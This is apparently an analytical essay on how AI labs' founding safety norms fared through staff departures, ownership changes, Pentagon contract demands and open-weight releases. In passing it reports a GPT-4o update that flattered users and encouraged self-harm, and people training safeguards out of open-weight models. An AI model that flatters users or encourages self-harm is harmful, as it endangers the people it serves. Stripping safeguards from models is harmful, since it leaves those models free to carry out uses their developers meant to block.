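The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had promised them jobs and already had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology. Without that promise, 700 people would have had to look for work separately. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Their letter therefore can't show how much of Altman's support came from loyalty, but it does show that being a founder was not enough to win. Sutskever, a founder and the chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, and he changed sides within three days.

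People still dispute whether the crisis had much to do with deployment norms. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which suggests that the directors had little control over releases well before the crisis. But OpenAI, summarizing a law firm's review, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Neither source is neutral, since Toner had lost her board seat and OpenAI published only a summary of a review it had paid for.

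### Why safety staff resigned

The best-known resignations since then came from people who worked on safety or talked publicly about it. Their stated reasons vary more than the phrase "safety exodus" implies.

| Person and lab | Date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | He wanted to start a personally meaningful project, and said he trusted OpenAI to build safe AGI |
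| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety, and his team had struggled to get computing power |
| John Schulman, OpenAI | August 2024 | He wanted to concentrate on alignment research, and said OpenAI had not failed to support it |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | He wanted more independence and freedom to publish |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | He had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and wanted different work |
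| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | She objected to advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly |

Leike's complaint is the easiest to connect to a specific promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team he led with Sutskever, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike said the team had often been short of computing power. In *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded from Leike's case and others that capitalism "and the drive to be a public company won". That may be true, but Leike did not say so, and it doesn't match the reasons Schulman gave.

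A run of departures can look like a protest even when most of the people leaving had other reasons. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) grouped the February resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic together, although Hitzig's objection to advertising had little in common with Sharma's broader unease. When OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described his exit as part of a wider leadership shake-up. The Chinese-language 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) lists at least 11 senior departures from OpenAI between April and July. Most of the people it names worked on products, sales or data centres, and three joined Meta.

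Some early staff leave without a public dispute. Brad Lightcap joined OpenAI when it was a small research lab and left after eight years to "start something new", according to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026). OpenAI lost as much memory of its early years as it would have if he had left in protest.

Headlines can also exaggerate someone's role. The Russian state outlet Sputnik headlined its report *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), although Robinson had led only OpenAI's work on safety transparency.

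People who leave and speak out are not representative of everyone who leaves, let alone of the whole staff. Contented employees seldom publish resignation letters, and unhappy ones may keep quiet to protect their shares or friendships. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign, but praise or silence from people who left under those terms is weak evidence of their views.

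Critics may have interests too. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that his attempts to put guardrails on Grok made him a target for the company's leaders, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). He now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and wants a court to find in his favour. These interests don't make his account false. Testimony is more convincing when it matches a document or comes at the speaker's expense. Coxon's meets the second condition, since NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested.

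### Leaving as a loss and as a transfer

Safety researchers who resign give up whatever say they had in the lab's next release. But they may bring norms to another lab, as Leike and Schulman could have done when they joined Anthropic. Anthropic is the main test of how much influence people can gain this way.

Anthropic's founders brought a great deal of experience from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led research. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) reports that co-founder Jared Kaplan had been a consultant on GPT-3 and OpenAI's programming model Codex, and later developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

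Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and at first their new lab released its models more cautiously than OpenAI did. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between its model and those already available had narrowed. OpenAI thus helped determine how long the founders could follow the cautious norm they had brought to Anthropic.

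Nobody knows whether the seven would have delayed ChatGPT if they had stayed, or whether Altman would have overruled them. After leaving, they may have influenced OpenAI in other ways, such as by publishing a safety policy first. At Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, Amodei argued that if a company could make the right choices on safety and still succeed, "others in our industry will be inspired to do the same", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Shares Soar 34% On Market Debut, Valuation Hits $2 Trillion*. By this argument, influence depends on commercial success, so the company has a safety reason to compete as well as a financial one.

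Coxon's account suggests that Anthropic's founders passed on their beliefs about the danger more successfully than their restraint. Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risks. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

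This is one person's impression, and Coxon had spent less than a year at Anthropic. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Amodei sounded more restrained at the stock market debut, where he promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. The two positions are compatible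 if Anthropic means to wait until each model is safe but not to fall behind deliberately. That leaves open what it would do if safety checks took so long that it fell behind.

In his essay, Lambert objected to leaving on practical grounds. Training large models depends on accumulated equipment, data and know-how, so "every fork in the road takes increasingly long to recover from". He thought it more useful to make ChatGPT or Google's Gemini somewhat safer than to build a perfectly safe system that nobody used. He suggested that safety researchers unhappy at OpenAI might do the most good by joining Google, and admitted that those who stayed would have to accept being less important than before.

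A lab founded by people who left another lab can evidently catch up with it. In 2024 Lambert found it hard to be optimistic about Anthropic's future as an independent company, but two years later investors valued it at about $2 trillion. In November 2026 Brockman conceded that earlier that year OpenAI "wasn't even in the conversation" about AI systems that write software by themselves (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

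But Lambert claimed that each new lab would find it harder, and Anthropic's founders left before the race became so expensive. Musk founded xAI two years later with far more money than most founders could raise. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he told staff at a company SpaceX had just bought that xAI had "fallen behind". Poor management could explain that as well as a late start could. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which are newer still, have both lost founders to larger competitors. These cases fit Lambert's prediction but are too few to establish it.

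### What staff can demand

Employees who stay can exert pressure by threatening to leave. Brookings treats the reversal of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 as an example of the power employees have when their skills are scarce. But Microsoft and most other investors wanted the same outcome as the staff. Measuring the power of scarcity alone would require cases in which employees opposed the lab's funders, as Google staff did in their 2018 protest over Project Maven, a military contract.

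In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees' shares. Within days, the company dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. This was a success for critics, but it was a small concession for OpenAI and did not change who could use its models or what tests were run before release.

The argument from scarce talent also assumes that employees have less reason than executives to maximise the value of the company's stock. That assumption was more plausible when Brookings published the argument than it is at Anthropic now, if 96% of staff do hold shares worth over $1 million. But wealth could also make protest easier, because people who no longer need to work have less to fear from dismissal. Which effect is stronger won't be clear until some time after the flotation.

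Brookings proposed giving employees a formal voice, such as an elected director or a council that advises executives. Anthropic has done something a little like this by giving employees other than the founders a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz explains that these votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares employees have pledged to charity, and that employees and founders together can overrule the independent trust that elects most of the board. Early employees probably have the most shares to pledge, so the arrangement may preserve some of their influence as the workforce grows. But the special shares lapse when the founders' share does, so they do not give staff a way to defend the founders' norms once the founders have gone.

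In July 2026 lab staff published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's essay of 12 September had almost the same title. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his argument that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The similar titles suggest that the letter influenced him, or at least that he wanted to be seen answering it. The attack on Hugging Face, which also became public in July, may have prompted the essay too. Coxon himself thought the attack had made agreements between American labs to slow down more feasible.

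Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" in his resignation thread, published four days before Amodei's essay, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither promised to slow down on its own. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that month and accused them of giving confidential information to an AI safety organisation. It is unclear from the accusation alone whether they were protesting against a company policy.

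AI may weaken employees' bargaining position. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that engineers increasingly direct and review its work. The few people who can still find its mistakes or choose good research problems may become even more valuable. But if most of a lab's employees left, as OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023, the lab could probably keep more of its work going than it could have then.

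## What changed when labs gained new owners and investors

Employees can threaten to leave a lab, but its owners can replace the managers and choose the customers. Founders at several labs expected this and tried to protect their early norms with contract terms, special shares or control by a non-profit. These protections have a mixed record as labs, staff and computing power come under fewer owners, though a common view is that they fail.

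| Lab | Early safeguard or norm | Legal power behind it | Event that tested it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | No military or intelligence use | A term of the 2014 sale, never published | Google's Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Google allowed any lawful use |
| OpenAI | Control by a non-profit, and a cap on profits | The company's founding documents and state charity law | A plan to end the non-profit's control, 2024 | The non-profit kept control, but the cap went |
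| Anthropic | A trust that elects directors, and a ban on two military uses | Special shares, and contract terms | The Pentagon's demand to lift the ban, 2025–26 | Anthropic kept the ban and lost the customer |
| Meta | Open publication | None | New AI leadership, 2025 | Meta keeps its flagship model closed |
| xAI | A public purpose alongside profit | Nevada company law | No outside test | xAI dropped it before its mergers |
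| Hugging Face | Open hosting of other developers' models | None known | Sale to Nvidia, 2026 | Too early to tell |

### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to Hassabis, the sale agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab until June 2026, quotes this condition in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, published by the AI news site Transformer. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, but never named its members.

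Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell who could have enforced the condition. People who sell a company can normally sue a buyer who breaks the contract, but DeepMind's founders worked for the buyer after the sale and needed its money. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million and Google waived a debt of £1.1 billion.

The founders spent years negotiating for more independence. They proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure that non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported that May. Hassabis told his biographer, in remarks Turner quotes, that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, without depending on anyone's good faith. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a say in decisions.

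DeepMind's health business had already shown how easily a safeguard could disappear under Google's ownership. In 2016 Suleyman promised that DeepMind would never link British patients' data to Google accounts or products, and the lab appointed a panel of outsiders to review the work. Two years later Google announced that it would take over the health team, and the panel ended. Google said the hospitals still controlled the data, so the promise may have held, but DeepMind's panel was no longer there to check.

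In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis became head of the combined group, and Dean, who had co-founded Google Brain, became Google's chief scientist. Both men gained influence over Google's main products because the new group built Google's Gemini models. But the merger also made it harder to apply the 2014 condition, which banned military use of DeepMind's technology. While DeepMind was separate, Google could sell AI from its other teams to an army and still honour the condition. Once the two labs built Gemini together, the ban had to cover most of Google's AI or have little effect.

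### Project Maven and the AI Principles

In 2017 Google began helping the US military analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract, according to Fortune (2026).

That June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. He ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but said Google would keep working with the military in other areas. The same year, Hassabis, Dean and other senior staff signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

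DeepMind's founders had wanted a military ban for their lab, and Google's AI Principles now applied a similar, somewhat narrower rule to a company of about 85,000 people. The principles are therefore the best example of a large owner spreading a cautious norm, although the pressure for them came from Google's own staff, and there is little public evidence that DeepMind's founders were responsible for it. No contract or law backed the principles, so the managers who had issued them could also withdraw them across the whole company.

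### The end of the weapons pledge

Google dropped both prohibitions on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, announced the change in a post that cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. According to Turner, Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner thinks cannot be true. Hassabis may have meant a more general principle, for instance that the benefits of a use should outweigh its risks. If so, it stayed the same only because it is vague enough to permit both the old policy and the new one.

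By early 2026 the Pentagon was asking AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models. Google at first proposed conditions similar to those Anthropic had demanded, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). On 27 April, more than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked Pichai in an open letter to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could not see how the military used its models on secret networks. Google signed the deal that day. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays the terms from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the deal.

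Google's contract with the Pentagon permits "any lawful government purpose". It states that Google's AI is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

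In reply, a spokesperson for Google's public-sector business called the contract an extension of one signed in November, and said Google still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also appealed to a founding tradition, but to Google's rather than DeepMind's. He told staff that "we have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", as quoted in Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*.

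Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to monitor compliance, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Junior employees reviewed it, but their seniors never replied. Turner also had lunch with Dean and hoped he would threaten to resign. Dean had publicly opposed mass surveillance and had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because he thinks that if Dean had, Google would have obtained at least one binding limit.

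That guess is the weakest part of Turner's account. He doesn't claim to have seen the negotiations, and Google might have let Dean go. His account of his own proposal is more reliable, and the reported contract supports his main complaint. Two early developers held some of the most senior research posts at the company, both had signed the 2018 pledge, and the military accepted no enforceable limit. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but still concludes that relying on influence from inside the company does not work, and that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

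Employees had less power in 2026 than in 2018. About one Google employee in 20 signed the Maven letter, but only roughly one in 300 signed the letter of April 2026, after the workforce had more than doubled. Fortune (2026) also traces a decline in their influence since Maven. The Pentagon also had more alternatives and could have managed without Google. On 1 May it named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

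Some DeepMind staff still acted on the older norm. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, who joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal and resigned in October. She joined nine years after DeepMind's sale to Google, so the lab's early reputation evidently still attracted people who shared its founders' original position on military work.

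### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid the problem of owners by starting a non-profit. When they added a capped-profit arm in 2019, they left the non-profit's board in control of it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the non-profit.

The non-profit's control over OpenAI failed in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to convert the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and to end the non-profit's control. Altman and Brockman were then running the company, and Musk was already suing it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, OpenAI announced that the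 non-profit would keep control.

OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Delaware's attorney general made this rule a condition of her approval.

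OpenAI's non-profit Foundation lost the right to everything above the profit caps and received about 26% of the shares, worth some $130 billion at the time. How much it gave up depends on how rich the company becomes. If OpenAI eventually produced $10 trillion for its owners, and the old caps would have limited investors to $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the 2019 arrangement. A 26% share would bring it $2.6 trillion, not counting a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises enough. The new arrangement therefore gives the Foundation much less if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich, which is the case the founders had designed the cap for.

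The Foundation's remaining formal powers appear strong, but nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when the conversion took effect. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors to be independent of the company's board within a year. No public record shows the safety committee stopping a release that OpenAI's executives wanted, so outsiders can't tell how the committee would act in a dispute.

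OpenAI's military policy changed on a different schedule. Its rules for users banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when it removed those words while the 2019 structure was still in place. In February 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Fortune quoted her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

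### Anthropic's trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic's founders also wanted to limit what investors could demand. The company is a public benefit corporation, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they can replace the directors they elect with others who would.

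For now, the founders' own special share matters at least as much, since its majority vote also decides who the other three directors are. After that share lapses, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace most of the directors in one year. If the trust's share also disappears, the directors must still follow the company's public purpose. That protection is fairly weak, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance competing interests. A member of the public harmed by a model could not.

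Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 when trading began on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and that six suppliers and technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, invested another $26 billion. Google and Amazon each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. None of these investors can outvote the founders or the trust.

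Suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without votes, and the founders can't use their special voting shares to cancel the company's bills. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, which is about $68 billion a year. If Anthropic stopped releasing models and its sales stayed level, the year's computing bills alone would slightly exceed its revenue. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, enough to pay those bills nearly twice, so it could afford a pause of a year or so, but a long pause would be much harder.

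### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic faced its clearest test while it was still private. American intelligence agencies had used a special version of Claude since 2024, and the government had accepted terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal, fully autonomous warfare. *Judge says the Pentagon can't designate AI company Anthropic a 'supply chain risk'* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded the removal of those terms in autumn 2025. The Pentagon said it had no particular wish to do either but would not let a contractor tell it how to use a product.

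Dario Amodei refused, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that did business with the military. Days earlier Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

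Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them, and that the company had no hidden access to the models it supplied for national security, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

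The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and doesn't require an adversary or a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority held that this training was manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

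Under the ruling, training a model to refuse certain uses can justify excluding a lab from the Pentagon's supply chain. Labs have good reason to also train models this way when a contract bans those uses, because the ban depends on the customer's good faith, particularly on secret networks. The decision does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, and the company is considering a further appeal.

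The founders kept their norm, but it is doubtful that this affected military practice, because the Pentagon moved to suppliers with looser terms. There is no public sign that the trust played a part in the refusal. Refusing was expensive, but a fast-growing company with a founder in charge could afford it. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter, although the company told the court that the designation could cost it billions.

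### Meta and xAI

Meta changed its release policy while Zuckerberg kept control of most of the shareholder votes. FAIR, the research group LeCun directed, published its papers and code, and from 2023 Meta also published the weights of its Llama models, under a licence with some restrictions. Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that openness suited Meta because it did not make its money by selling access to models.

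Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division that took in FAIR. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. LeCun left at the end of the year. Meta launched its next flagship model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). It kept the model's weights private, but in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

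LeCun's norm had no legal protection, but it needed none while Zuckerberg agreed with him. The change could reflect Wang's arrival, the pressure to catch up with rivals or the cost of the new models, though not a new owner. The three possible causes arose too close together to tell apart.

xAI gave up its founders' one formal safeguard before its first merger. Musk registered the company in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which commits a company to a public purpose alongside profit. It had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. xAI merged with his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).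 Outside shareholders now have an interest in Grok's success, but Musk was in charge before and after each merger, so it is hard to attribute any change in how xAI releases its models to the mergers.

### Ownership, competition and government demand

The Pentagon's demand comes close to a controlled comparison, because four labs faced much the same request within months of each other.

| Lab | Who controlled it in early 2026 | Response to "all lawful use" |
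|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders and a trust | Refused |
| OpenAI | A non-profit, with a founder as chief executive | Accepted, but says it kept control of its safeguards |
| xAI | A founder, through SpaceX | Accepted |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Accepted, and agreed to adjust its safety filters |

Government demand explains the labs' decisions better than consolidation does. OpenAI had outside investors, but no company had bought it, so it should have refused if consolidation were the main reason labs accepted. Three labs with very different owners accepted, and the fourth, Anthropic, lost the Pentagon as a customer. Google signed two months after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But government demand can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic faced the most pressure and still refused.

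Ownership seems to determine who can refuse. Amodei could say no because nobody above him could reverse the decision, while Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai. Google owns all of DeepMind and a very large stake in Anthropic, yet only DeepMind's models came under Google's Pentagon contract, so a lab can evidently take an investor's money without giving the investor control.

It is less clear that an independent DeepMind would have refused the contract. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that ended the weapons pledge, and if he believed what he wrote about competition among nations, he might have signed the same contract as head of his own company. Someone who blames consolidation could answer that ten years inside Google had changed his views. There is no way to test that, so the case shows that he lost the power to refuse, but not whether he would have used it.

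Anthropic's conduct in one week of February 2026 is better evidence about competition. On 24 February its new safety policy took effect without the old pledge to pause, which its leaders dropped largely because rivals might not pause too. Three days later the government moved to cut the company off because it would not give up its bans on two uses. The founders, the trust and the investors were the same on both days. The difference may be that a pause hurts a company more the longer rivals keep going, whereas a ban on two uses loses it a known group of customers. Founders who keep control can apparently defend a narrow norm against a powerful customer more easily than a broad one against competitors.

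Changes in what labs publish also fit the competitive explanation. OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its best models years before its restructuring, and Meta did the same without a change in its controlling shareholder. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind, which had had the same owner for 11 years, had begun to hold back some strategically important papers for six months. Consolidation may have made these decisions easier to carry out, but similar changes happened without it.

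The sale of Hugging Face may eventually provide a cleaner test. Its founders built the main public site for sharing open models, and Nvidia has promised to leave it open (*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, The Next Web, 2026). A host can impose norms on thousands of developers at once. In 2022, for example, Hugging Face blocked downloads of a model that its creator had trained on posts from an abusive Internet forum. Nvidia could keep such rules, tighten them or drop them.

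Nvidia currently has its own reason to keep the site open, because people who download models need chips to run them. The founders' norm also favors openness, so if the site stays open, it will be hard to tell which of the two is responsible. The two would conflict if popular models on the site began to run best on a competitor's chips. If Nvidia still hosted and promoted those models as much as others, that would be good evidence that the founders' norm had survived the sale.

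## What survives once model weights are public

Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but neither it nor the model's developer can delete copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model, but it may gain influence over design, because others can build directly on its work.

### Powers that end with a download

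*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists the powers a model's host has after launch and concludes that a developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, discuss some weaker tools that remain. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI is a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

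| Power over a hosted model | What the developer has left after a download |
|---|---|
| Monitor requests and spot unusual activity | Indirect signs, such as modified copies on public sites |
| Limit how much each customer uses | Nothing |
| Cut off a customer | A lawsuit for breach of the licence, if the developer can identify the user |
| Update the safeguards | A new version, which people may ignore |
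| Investigate abuse | Hidden marks in the model or its output, which others can remove |
| Withdraw the model | Removal of the original page, while other copies remain |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases. When it was written, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

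Concordia AI and Z.AI cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 on two further problems. Developers usually cannot trace misuse of a downloaded model to its source, and small increases in risk can add up over several releases even if each one looks acceptable. The second problem is worse when nobody can withdraw a release.

Some of these powers pass to other companies. A firm that rents out an open-weight model from its own servers can monitor its customers and cut them off, as the original developer could. People who want a very large model often need such a firm. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, though the mean was 20.8 billion. A model with 406 million parameters can run on an ordinary laptop, where no company supervises its use.

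Developers can also try to build limits into the weights, but Casper and colleagues warn that people have already trained the safeguards out of thousands of text models. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model on harmless data. Removing dangerous material before the first training run seems to work better, because users cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Researchers have had some success with this method in dangerous areas of biology, but much less with general habits such as refusing harmful requests. At the hypothetical lab of Ines and Paul, a head of safety removed fraudulent letters from the training data. A real lab would probably have less success, since fraud relies mostly on ordinary persuasive writing.

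The licence is the last formal limit on use. Meta's Llama licence requires anyone who passes on a model, or a modified version of it, to include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". It also bans uses such as warfare, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Llama despite the ban. The licence probably restrains large companies, which Meta can identify and sue, much more than users Meta can't find.

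OpenAI did not try to keep this kind of control over gpt-oss and chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no limits on use. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run these models on isolated classified networks without a relationship with OpenAI or a negotiated usage policy. OpenAI avoids the kind of dispute Anthropic had with the Pentagon, but only by giving up any say over how the military uses the models.

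### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied what models inherit from one another. They collected the descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where people who upload a model can add a tag naming the "parent" they made it from, and used these tags to build family trees. One tree began with a version of IBM's Granite 3.1 and contained 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 "children", five fine-tuned and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some other trees were almost 40 generations deep.

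To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the terms in each model's metadata, such as its language, task and licence. They gave rare terms more weight by multiplying the number of times a term appeared by the inverse of the share of models that had it. Each model then became a list of numbers, and the similarity of models A and B was

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|),

where A · B means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |A| is the square root of A · A. Suppose half of all models have the tag "English", which gives it a weight of 2, and one in ten has each of "medicine", "law" and "French", which gives these a weight of 10. An English medical model and an English legal model would score 4 ÷ 104, or about 0.04. The English medical model and a French medical model would score 100 ÷ √(104 × 200), or about 0.69.

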